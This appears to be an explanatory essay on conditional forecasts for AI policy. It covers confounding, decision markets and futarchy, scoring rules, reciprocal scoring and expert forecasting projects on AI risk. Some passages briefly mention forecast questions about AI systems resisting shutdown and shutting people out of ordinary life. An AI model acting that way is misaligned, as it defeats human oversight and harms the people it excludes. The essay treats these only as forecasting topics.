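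Randomising the decision always works, because no other factor can influence a coin toss. Organisers need to randomise only some decisions. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, the organisers refund all bets and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it shows 20, a coin toss settles the decision and the bets count. Forecasters then have a reason to estimate what the action would cause, but the decision-maker must be willing to accept the result of the toss. Dynomight hopes that NATO would never decide on a no-fly zone this way, and a legislature is also very unlikely to pause an industry on a coin toss. A regulator could draw lots for smaller measures, such as which developers to audit first, but the results would provide little evidence about the effects of a national pause.

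Some events are nearly random without anyone arranging it. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed forecasts that count only if an election is nearly tied, since the winner is then decided almost by chance. A forecaster could similarly compare worlds in which a pause bill passes by one vote with worlds in which it fails by one. However, closeness can have its own effects. A narrow win might cause riots, and companies might resist a pause that barely passed. The comparison also covers unusual worlds. In the invented case, a vote that close would probably mean that a shock had already happened, so the comparison would give an effect closer to 5 points than to the 2 points that apply in calm times.

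Forecasters can rule out reverse causation by measuring outcomes only after the policy starts. Hanson has also suggested markets on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive, and a falling share price can lead to a dismissal. To avoid counting that fall as an effect of the dismissal, forecasters can predict the share price two years from now if the dismissal happens within the next month. For the pause, they could count only disasters that begin after the pause starts, which excludes any disaster that prompted it.

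But a confounder can come before both the decision and the outcome. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has just bought the company and may hate its chief executive enough to fire them and then ruin the company out of spite. A firing would be evidence of that hatred, so the forecast share price would be lower given a firing even if the chief executive was terrible. The invented pause has the same problem, since the disasters all come after Congress decides and the conditional forecasts still suggest the wrong direction for the pause's effect.

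Controlling for the confounder means asking for separate forecasts with and without it. For the pause, these are the risks of 85%, 90%, 4% and 6%, which the adjustment formula combines. Dynomight dislikes this approach, partly because the answer depends on how the question defines the confounder. Dynomight's example is "recession", and "shock" is at least as hard to define. The questions also have to cover every confounder, and each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of questions. Ten such confounders would require 2,048 forecasts, nearly all about situations that will never occur.

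Controlling for consequences of the policy is also a mistake. For instance, a US pause might cause foreign developers to speed up. A forecast that compares only worlds in which they sped up by the same amount leaves out that part of the pause's effect.

The front-door rule, which *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) derives step by step, can estimate a policy's effect even when nobody can measure the confounder. The rule needs an intermediate variable that carries the policy's whole effect and that the confounder does not influence directly. For a pause, the amount of compute used for training may not qualify, because frightened companies might cut their training after a shock even without a law. The shock would then be a confounder that influences compute directly, and the rule would fail.

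### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch has a simpler remedy, which it sells as "decision forecasts". The user states an outcome and the options, and the company's AI forecaster receives an additional instruction to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who will decide soon, and to forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical. FutureSearch's documentation, *Decision*, adds that the forecaster should reason about how each option would affect the outcome, and never from what the choice would reveal about the world. This amounts to deleting the arrows into the action in a causal diagram.

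FutureSearch limits its claim about the instruction to decisions that someone specific will make soon, that are hard to reverse, and for which that person supplies the context. It says that when a conditional forecast fails to reflect causes, at least one of these conditions is usually missing. This is based on failures its writer has seen over the years, and he does not present data.

It matters that a single person makes the decision, because a forecaster who imagines a committee starts to ask what would make its members agree, and so what state the world must be in. Congress is in effect a very large committee. Passing a law normally takes majorities in both houses and the president's signature, so Claude Opus 5 had good reason to ask what could persuade them all. The policymaker in FutureSearch's test also controlled only their own support. If that support raised the chance of a pause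 from 1.5% to 2%, and a pause lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, backing the pause would lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

The context probably does the most to remove confounding. A forecaster who knows everything that a decision depends on learns nothing from the decision. In the invented case, a forecaster who knows that no shock has happened would answer 4% and 6%, and the difference is the true effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* quotes a 2013 passage in which Hanson described the opposite situation. If decision-makers know things that forecasters do not, their decision reveals some of that information, and the forecasts reflect it as well as the decision's effect. A minister could show a forecaster a confidential briefing, but hundreds of legislators could not list everything that might sway them, and some of it would be secret.

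When a decision is far off, new confounders have time to appear. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives a hypothetical example in which traders bet, before the 2016 election, on whether there will be a nuclear attack on the United States. Kim Jong-un might lose power before the vote, which would affect both who wins and the chance of an attack. The traders put the chance of an attack at one in three if Hillary Clinton wins and one in four if Jeb Bush wins, even though they all agree that who wins has no effect on that chance.

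In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson warns about new information that arrives after the market sets a price but before the decision. He advises decision-makers to announce the timing of a decision shortly before they make it, and to let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests splitting it into steps, with waiting as an option at each one. A pause bill usually spends months in Congress, which leaves plenty of time for a shock between an early forecast and the final vote. A forecast made on the day of that vote would have less of this problem.

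Reversible decisions create a different difficulty because their options are unclear. If Congress rejects a pause this month, it may pass one next month, so "no pause" could mean no pause ever or just no pause yet. A pause can also be short, like the six-month one the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 open letter. A forecaster who isn't told how long each option lasts has to guess, and may guess differently for the two options.

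A national pause therefore fails all four requirements, and FutureSearch admits in a note about its pause example, "We didn't fix this example". But another page of its documentation, *Forecast a Decision*, recommends the tool whenever someone decides the matter, including "a regulator or a government". Some official decisions come close to meeting the requirements. For example, an agency head who is about to grant or refuse a licence might be able to share the whole file. A company about to release a model with open weights also comes close, since nobody can recall the release.

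The company's preferred use is grantmaking. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by one of its employees, explains that a donation is itself evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor would not have supported a project they expected to fail. The employee ran the AI forecaster on 18 proposals related to AI safety, each at three levels of funding. One came from the campaign group ControlAI, which wants parliamentarians outside the United States to sign its statements. The forecaster put the chance of 250 signatories by the end of 2028 at 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, meeting the full request raised the forecast chance of success only from 78% to 81%.

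A donor could use that comparison to decide where money would make more difference. But the forecaster relied on web searches and didn't contact the applicants. The outcomes won't be known for years, and even then nobody will see the same project both with and without the donation. The post calls the forecast for no donation an "unconditional baseline", which is correct only if the donor is very unlikely to give.

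FutureSearch describes its approach as "not grounded in theory but in practice". Human forecasters can advise people on the effects of a choice without drawing causal diagrams, so the company reasoned that its AI forecaster should be able to do the same. Based on the reasoning it has observed, the company says the AI's advice appears to work as well as a great human forecaster's, but it reports no experiment comparing the two. The AI's published track record isn't enough to establish this either, because a forecaster can predict well what will happen and still be wrong about how the outcomes of two options would differ. Since the company sells these forecasts, its claim needs an independent test.

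### Can the policy be the only thing that changes?

Some forecasters doubt that anyone should ask for a forecast of a policy's effect. Molly Hickman of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the institute's studies have asked for the probability of an outcome if some policy is in place by a given year. Participants understandably considered what the policy's adoption would imply about the world. The institute could tell them to hold everything else equal, but Hickman thinks they would then be "hardly forecasting anymore". Nobody could score such a forecast, because a world in which only the policy changes never occurs.

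If the United States paused frontier training, foreign developers might speed up, researchers might move abroad and chip makers would look for other customers. A forecast that assumed none of these reactions would describe a world that no government could bring about.

Under P(Y | do(a)), everyone who would react to the policy can still do so, because the intervention removes the causal graph's arrows into the policy but keeps the arrows out of it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out Judea Pearl's definitions of total and controlled direct effects. The total effect of a policy is the change in the outcome when everything that follows from the policy can respond. The controlled direct effect is the change when the analyst fixes some intermediate variable, such as the speed of foreign developers.

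Suppose that in the invented case a pause would lower the risk from 7.7% to 4.6% if foreign developers carried on as before. But they speed up in response, which adds one percentage point and brings the risk to 5.6%. The controlled direct effect is a reduction of about 3 points, and the total effect is a reduction of about 2. A government deciding whether to pause needs the total effect, because it cannot order foreign developers to ignore what it does. FutureSearch's standard instruction likewise includes the sentence "Do not hold everyone else's behavior fixed". The forecaster should hold equal whatever was already settled before the decision, such as whether a shock had happened.

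A single policy can have several effects, because other people's reactions depend on how the decision-maker carries it out. FutureSearch's author says he used to think that a donation had one well-defined effect, but now thinks the effect depends on matters such as whether the donation is public, since a public one may attract other donors. The sample code in FutureSearch's documentation tells the forecaster to assume that no other donor will replace a refused grant, which would make the grant look more valuable than if others might step in. A pause that Congress passes on its own needs a separate forecast from one that it passes as part of a treaty with China.

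Hickman's point about scoring is harder to answer. If Congress passes a pause, we can see whether a disaster follows but not what would have happened without the pause. Even whether a disaster follows is a poor test of an effect forecast. In the invented case, the correct probability of disaster if someone imposes a pause is 5.6%, but disasters follow 58% of the pauses that Congress passes, so a forecaster scored on those pauses would do better by answering 58%. This conflict disappears if the question also states whether a shock came first. After a shock, the correct probability is 85% whether Congress chooses to pass the pause or someone imposes it.

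## How can forecasters be rewarded for honest conditional forecasts?

When a forecaster gives the risk of disaster both with and without a pause, only one of the two numbers can be checked against what happens. The forecaster could have been careless about the other, or misstated it on purpose, without penalty. Honesty is much easier to reward when the outcome will become known whatever anyone decides.

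### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. One example is the quadratic rule, which Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use to illustrate their results. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and the event happens, the score is

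2p − [p² + (1 − p)²]

If the event doesn't happen, 2(1 − p) replaces 2p.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. A report of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. A report of 90% scores 0.98 or −0.62, for an expected score of 0.50. A report of 50% scores 0.50 either way. In general, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the expected score by 2d², so forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe.

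Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the rule paid p when the event happened and 1 − p when it didn't, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% but 0.70 from reporting 100%. A flat fee of $5 is proper, since lying earns no more than honesty, but it gives forecasters no reason to be accurate. A useful rule is therefore strictly proper, meaning that every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one.

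A market can use the same rule to pay many forecasters. They take turns changing the current estimate, and each receives the new estimate's score minus the old one's, so they earn money only by improving the estimate. Forecasters who think only about their current forecast do best by being honest, but those who plan to trade again may do better by misleading the others first and correcting the error later.

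### Conditional markets and futarchy

A conditional market extends betting to forecasts about actions by refunding every bet if the condition fails. Take a contract on a disaster given a pause. If Congress passes a pause, the contract pays $1 if a disaster follows and nothing otherwise. If Congress passes no pause, buyers get their money back. A trader who pays x for this contract expects a profit of

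P(pause) × [P(disaster | pause) − x]

This is zero when x equals the conditional probability, so trading should push the price there.

However, traders also expect less profit when the condition is less likely. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a pause at 1.5%. A trader who found the contract 10 cents too cheap would expect to make only 0.15 cents, and the purchase would tie up their money until the deadline. Few people would do much research for that return, so prices conditional on unlikely policies may be inaccurate even if every trader is honest.

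In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decisions. In a decision market, the organiser opens a market for each possible action and compares the prices. Hanson soon named the use of decision markets in government "futarchy". Voters and their representatives would decide what to value and define a numerical measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on what that measure would be with and without a proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy if the price was higher with it.

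Confounding can distort these prices as it does other conditional forecasts, and in his post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that the prices may not show what each decision would cause. Using the prices to choose the policy also creates a new problem, because a trader can influence which bets count.

### Why a trader may misreport

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates as more likely to be profitable. The current estimates are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader to act agrees with the estimate for wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance.

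If this trader is honest, the estimate for solar drops to 1/3, which is below wind's 2/5. The company invests in wind and cancels the solar market. The trader earns nothing for correcting a large error, because the correction was in the cancelled market and the estimate for wind has not changed.

The trader can do better by correcting solar's probability to 1/3 and claiming that wind has no chance of being profitable. The company then invests in solar, which the trader privately considers the worse investment. The false claim doesn't lower the trader's score, because the company cancels the wind market, and the correction to solar has an expected score of 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9.

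Othman and Sandholm first described this problem in 2010. The lie is safest for the last trader, because no one has time to respond. If another trader did have time, they could raise the forecast for wind from zero back to 2/5, which would make the company choose wind. That trader would then expect to earn 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, and the liar would expect to lose the same amount. But a market has to close at some point, so there is always a last trader who can lie without being corrected.

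Someone with a stake in the decision has a further reason to lie. The 2/9 in the example comes from the market alone, but a chip maker could gain or lose far more from a cap on compute than from any bet about it. Better-informed traders eventually take a manipulator's money in an ordinary prediction market, whereas a manipulator who bets against an option in a decision market until the government rejects it gets those bets refunded.

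### Randomising the decision

Chen, Kash and colleagues published a solution in 2011. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks, and draws one at random. The market then divides each trader's score by the probability of the action drawn. The score is therefore multiplied by 20 if that action had a 5% chance, and by about 1.05 if it had a 95% chance.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show why this works. Let d(a) be the probability of action a, and let s(a) be the score a trader expects for their forecast about a if the decision-maker takes it. The trader's overall expected score is

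Σₐ d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = Σₐ s(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the trader has nothing to gain by changing them. The expected score is the same as if someone could check the forecast for every action. In the energy example, the trader would expect 2/9 for correcting solar whichever investment the market favoured, and lying about wind would lower their expected score.

The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the score by that chance, so that less likely questions are worth more when they are marked.

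Both parts of the scheme are necessary. Suppose two traders disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report would earn both traders the same amount, so no payment rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief about that action. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action has a nonzero chance of being taken.

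A small amount of randomisation causes few bad decisions but can put a lot of money at risk. Suppose each point of score is worth $100, and a trader raises an estimate from 50% to 80%. In an ordinary market, the trader gains $42 if the event happens and loses $78 if it doesn't, so a trader who believes the 80% estimate has an expected profit of $18. In a randomised decision market, the expected profit is still $18, but the possible loss grows as the action becomes less likely to be chosen.

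| Chance of the action | Score multiplied by | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | $78 |
| 50% | 2 | $156 |
| 5% | 20 | $1,560 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $78,000 |

If traders have to deposit enough to cover any losses, a trader needs $1,560 to make this forecast about an action with a 5% chance, and 19 times out of 20 earns nothing from it. If the chance is 0.1%, only a rich trader could take part.

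The organiser's possible loss grows too. If traders correctly move an estimate from 50% to certainty, the organiser pays them $50 in an ordinary market and $1,000 if the action had a 5% chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues therefore give each action a minimum probability, equal to its largest possible payment in an ordinary market divided by the organiser's budget. The most attractive action gets whatever probability is left. With a budget of $1,000 and a largest payment of $50, the minimum is 5%, so an organiser with two options can choose the better one 95% of the time. With 20 options, the minimums add up to 100%, so the organiser has to choose entirely at random.

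Traders would need less capital if the organiser announced 20 decisions, randomly selected one to be decided by lot, and refunded the bets on the others. Since only one market would pay out, traders could use the same deposit to back bets in all 20. But the organiser would need to have 20 decisions and be willing to leave any one of them to chance.

Governments will seldom accept such randomisation when deciding whether to cap compute or allow a model's release. If a market showed that publishing a model's weights was very dangerous, the government would still have to allow this irreversible release 5% of the time. It also cannot promise to randomise and then ignore an unwelcome draw, because traders who expected that would lose their incentive to forecast honestly for unlikely actions. Chen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a much smaller case, a manager choosing between two software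 developers. They say hiring the slower one on a random draw is "simply not credible behavior", and that practical use probably requires a more believable mechanism.

A smaller obstacle is that these markets require traders to state probabilities for every outcome of every action, when people are more used to buying and selling contracts at a price. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a version in which traders trade contracts instead. Their expected payoff is the same, although the spread of actual payoffs may differ. A decision-maker who would never leave a policy to chance would have the same objection to this version.

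### Paying for a recommendation

A government that won't randomise can ask an adviser which action to take and how well that action will turn out. The adviser forecasts only the recommended action, and the government takes it, so the government can check the forecast against the outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what payment would make an adviser honest about both the recommendation and the forecast.

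An ordinary proper scoring rule fails here because it rewards an adviser for recommending policies with predictable outcomes. Suppose the best policy has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad policy is certain to have one poor outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best policy and 1 for the bad one. The adviser would therefore score higher by recommending the bad policy and correctly predicting its poor outcome.

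Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. Each share might pay $1 per unit of value the decision-maker obtains. An adviser who holds shares wants that value to be as high as possible, so they recommend the best action. The decision-maker can find out how much value the adviser expects by selling the shares at rising prices, because the adviser will keep buying until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay.

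One simple version pays the adviser m × y − m²/2, where m is the value the adviser predicts for the recommended policy and y is the value that results. Suppose the adviser expects a value of 6 from one policy and 4 from another. Recommending the better policy and predicting 6 has an expected payment of 36 − 18 = 18. Predicting 8 for the same policy lowers the expected payment to 48 − 32 = 16, and recommending the worse policy with an honest prediction of 4 lowers it to 16 − 8 = 8.

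Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that keeps an adviser's recommendation honest can't also give the adviser a strict incentive to report honestly anything about the outcome beyond its expected value. A minister could therefore learn that an adviser expects a release to be worth 6, but couldn't use the same payment to elicit the chance that the model would help someone build a weapon. With several advisers, the mechanism should also prevent them from betting against the project, since an adviser who would profit from its failure has a reason to recommend decisions that make it fail.

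The decision-maker also has to measure the outcome as a single number. A company can use its market value, but a government would have to decide in advance how to weigh economic growth against the risk of a catastrophe, and then wait long enough to observe both. That is no easier than defining futarchy's measure of welfare. The results also assume that the adviser cares only about the payment. If an adviser owns shares in an AI company, the government's payment would have to outweigh the adviser's financial interest in those shares.

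### The coin-market experiment

Debate over decision markets picked up in 2025, when Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which presents a thought experiment with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, but the organiser will flip only the coin whose contract has the higher price and will refund all bets on the other.

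Coin A is slightly more likely than coin B to land heads, so it ought to have the higher price. Dynomight argued that traders would pay more for coin B because somebody might discover, before the market closes, whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contracts will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and buyers will get their money back.

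Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders on the play-money site Manifold. He opened a market for each coin and scheduled the reveal of coin B's type for 24 hours before the markets closed. According to Dynomight, as quoted by Hanson, everyone knew that coin A had the better chance of heads, but traders still bid coin B far above it. After Bailey revealed the type, the prices were correct by the close.

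The size of the distortion depends on how reliably the organiser flips the better coin after the reveal. Let α be the chance that the organiser flips the wrong one. The fair price of a coin B contract before the reveal is the chance of heads given that the organiser flips coin B, or

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

If the organiser never makes a mistake, the price is $1, because buyers can't lose. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the price is 93 cents. It falls to the correct 59 cents only when the chance of a mistake is 50%, because whether the coin is flipped then no longer depends on its type.

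Some readers replied that wrong prices don't matter as long as the best action has the highest price when the decision-maker chooses. One gave the example of a market on cancer treatments that includes amputating the patient's left leg. There is a 1% chance that tests will show this to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible idea. Traders can safely overpay for the contract while they expect a refund. But if its price rose so high that doctors might amputate without test results that support it, the holders would expect to lose money and would sell. Bailey's experiment is consistent with their argument, since its prices were correct at the close.

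Dynomight responded with a version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market on a 1, reveals coin B's type on a 2 and otherwise does nothing. The reveal and the close are equally likely to come first. If traders expect the organiser to flip coin B whenever the close comes first, then

P(organiser flips B) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795

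and the fair price of coin B before any reveal is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. That is above coin A's 60 cents, so the organiser will indeed flip coin B if the market closes without a reveal, even though coin A is the better choice.

The mistake makes a difference of only one percentage point here, but the difference can be much larger. If coin B had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would give a price of about 62 cents, and the organiser would still prefer coin B to coin A. So the reply about ranking can fail unless traders know that no more information will arrive before the decision.

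Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are badly biased and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information that arrives between the price and the decision, and thinks practical markets can avoid the problem with the measures described earlier. The two sides agree about the coins, so their remaining dispute is over how often real decisions can be arranged this way.

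Conditional forecasts can mislead when a decision depends on information that arrives after the forecast, as decisions about AI models often do. Suppose a company will decide next month whether to publish a model's weights, after it receives the results of a safety evaluation. There is a 30% chance that the evaluation finds a dangerous ability, in which case a release would have a 50% chance of causing serious harm. Otherwise, the chance of harm is 2%. If bets count only when the model is released, and traders expect the company to cancel the release after a bad result, the market price today will put the risk of harm at 2%. That forecast is correct for a release that follows a good evaluation, but it does not justify skipping the evaluation. Releasing the model now would carry a risk of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 2% = 16.4%, about eight times as high.

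Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix a market that cancels all bets whenever the closing price is too low, because a trader's beliefs about what would have happened in the cancelled cases never affect what they earn. The theorem, which Dynomight believed was new, is closely related to the result that Chen and colleagues published in 2011.

Their remedy works for the coins as well. Suppose the organiser flips the worse coin 5% of the time after the reveal. By itself this barely helps, as the price of coin B is still 96 cents. If the organiser also divides each trader's profit or loss by the probability of the flip, a buyer who pays U expects

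0.59 × (1 − U) − 0.41 × U = 0.59 − U

and the fair price is 59 cents. The rare flips of an always-tails coin now cost buyers 20 times as much, which makes up for all the times they would have received a refund.

### Questions that never resolve

These methods don't help when nobody will observe the outcome in time for payment to matter to the forecaster. A government may want to know how many people would have died under a policy it rejected, or what will happen in 2100. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each member according to how closely they predict the other group's median answer.

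The evidence is usually the best available guide to what careful forecasters will conclude. If you don't know the other group's members and can't communicate with them, you will probably do best by working out the answer and assuming that they will do the same. Ezra Karger and co-authors tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On questions that resolved, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The researchers then used the method when asking forecasters to estimate deaths from Covid-19 under different policies.

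The test on resolvable questions is encouraging, but it can't show that the Covid estimates were right, because nobody can observe deaths under policies that governments didn't adopt. Agreement between the groups would be only weak evidence that they were accurate, since both had read much the same news and research. The method also discourages dissent. A forecaster who believes that a policy would prevent 30% of deaths, but expects the other group's median to be 20%, earns more by answering 20%. This matters most when one person knows something that the others have missed. For a new AI policy, with few past cases to learn from, a mistake shared by both groups could go unnoticed.

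Asking people to predict one another's views can also confuse readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys specialists about the future of AI. In one survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. Some summaries presented these answers as the experts' probabilities for the three scenarios.

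The share of a panel that an expert predicts will choose "rapid" can differ from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 26%, which happens to be close to the expert's probability. But an expert who answers with the most likely share will say 5%, and a reader who takes that as a probability will think the expert has almost ruled out rapid progress. Another expert might answer 26% while being certain that progress will be moderate, because they expect about a quarter of the panel to judge it differently. Readers can't tell these beliefs apart from the published number unless the survey also asks each expert for their own probability.

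## How are conditional forecasts about AI policy gathered?

Researchers have gathered conditional forecasts about AI policy through interviews, workshops and surveys. In most of these projects, they asked how likely an outcome would be if some event happened. The main exception is an economic survey published in March 2026, whose respondents also estimated directly what difference several policies would make.

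### Building a conditional tree

A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works back to nearer events that would change a forecaster's estimate of it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried out the method between May 2022 and October 2023 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. They used human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the distant outcome, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000.

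Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would change that probability. The interviewee chose one event, gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The researchers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle with evidence. One question is whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

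To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how much the answer to each could be expected to change a person's forecast. Let p be the current probability of extinction and q the probability after learning an answer. They measured the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, the question's value of information is

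VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), p) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), p)

The most informative question possible would reveal whether extinction happens, and its value is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], where p is a person's probability of extinction. Dividing another question's value by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer is expected to remove.

The experts who rated the questions put extinction at about 17% on average, and thought it 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut people out in the way described. A "yes" would therefore raise their forecast to about 32%. Suppose they gave the event a 20% chance. The two branches have to average to 17%, so a "no" would lower the forecast to

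(17% − 0.2 × 32.3%) / 0.8 = 13%

The question would then remove about 4% of their uncertainty. If the event had only a 1% chance, the question would remove about 0.15%, even though a "yes" would nearly double the forecast.

The same averaging limits which probabilities a forecaster can consistently give. Someone who puts extinction at 17% and the event at 20% cannot put extinction above 85% given the event, because 20% of 85% is already 17%. The survey software checked for this mistake and asked people who made it to revise their answers.

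Eight superforecasters also rated the questions. They put the probability of extinction at only 0.25% on average. Their most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

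The comparison supports the method, but the ranking of individual questions is fragile. Only four to six experts rated each question, and the high score for the question about shutting people out depended heavily on one respondent. The researchers had also cut the 75 questions to a shortlist using judgements that took about a minute each. To test this filter, they added two questions picked at random from the lower half, and experts rated one of them second among all the questions for 2030. The filter may well have removed other questions that were just as good.

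McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, so the answers are conditional probabilities, not estimates of causal effects. Learning the answer to one of the platform questions, about restrictions on compute, would remove only 0.13% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The superforecasters may have thought that restrictions were unlikely or would not work. But they may also have believed that restrictions reduce the risk and that governments would impose them only if AI looked dangerous. The evidence of danger in a "yes" would then roughly cancel the reduction in risk, and an effective policy would look uninformative.

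### What conditional questions reveal about disagreement

The eight superforecasters had already debated AI risk in an "adversarial collaboration" that the institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 concerned experts and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

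The institute asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. A question can be very informative to both sides without bringing their forecasts closer together on average. Suppose a concerned forecaster says 20% and a sceptic says 0.1%, and both give some event a 50% chance. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 0.2%, and if it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0%. The gap between them will be either 29.8 or 10 percentage points, an average of 19.9, which is the same as it is now.

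The expected gap shrinks if the two disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the concerned forecaster gives the event an 80% chance and would move to 23% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't. The sceptic gives it a 20% chance and would move to 0.4% if it happens and almost zero if it doesn't, so either outcome will surprise one of them. An observer who gives the event a 50% chance should expect a gap of about 15 points.

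One of the best cruxes the participants found was about tests of whether AI systems can operate autonomously and resist being shut down. Resolving it was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. So most of the disagreement about 2100 would probably remain whatever happens by 2030, at least on the questions the participants examined. The sides were much closer on the probability of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with a median of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage, although the wider definition of harm may also explain why their forecasts were closer.

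Another highly informative crux for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Such a change would be good evidence about the danger, but persuading those experts would not in itself make AI safer. A government that chose policies by looking for the events that would most change forecasts could easily mistake evidence about the risk for a way to reduce it.

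Forecasts conditional on an AI disaster are also hard to interpret. The experts who rated the tree questions said they would become more worried if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life. But the concerned participants in the collaboration, many of whom were in both projects, said they would become less worried if a series of AI disasters killed many people or did great damage, mainly because they expected society to respond. These answers don't contradict each other, since the events differ and the groups were small, but they show that such forecasts combine what a disaster would reveal about AI with how people are expected to respond.

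Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three participants' lower forecasts already assume a response to the risk, so they are not a reason for governments to do less.

### Policies and the events that prompt them

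The workshop in which experts imagined terrorists blackmailing politicians also produced numerical forecasts. Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* that about 20 people took part over two days, in teams that mixed AI specialists with Metaculus's professional forecasters. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are the medians of their answers.

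Most questions were about either the odds of a policy given a warning event or the odds of a later development given a policy. In one question of the first type, participants gave US restrictions on training compute by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first and a 10% chance if it did not. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

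These answers can be used to calculate how unusual the worlds with restrictions would be. Suppose the chance of a moderate catastrophe in that period was 20%. The chance of restrictions would then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, and a catastrophe would have come first in 6/14, or 43%, of the worlds with restrictions. In the worlds without them, the figure would be 14/86, or 16%. Comparing the risk with and without compute restrictions would therefore mean comparing worlds in which AI had often already caused a moderate catastrophe with worlds in which it usually had not.

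The workshop's other compute forecasts, made in 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. Participants gave a 15% chance that governments would restrict compute capacity by 2027, 15% that they would require reports on large training runs by 2026, and 7% that they would enforce firmware updates to track the use of chips by 2028. They also gave a 68% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 if governments restricted compute, and 51% if they did not. Some reasoned that restrictions would cause this difference by preventing the leading companies from racing ahead with more compute, but participants were asked only for the two conditional probabilities.

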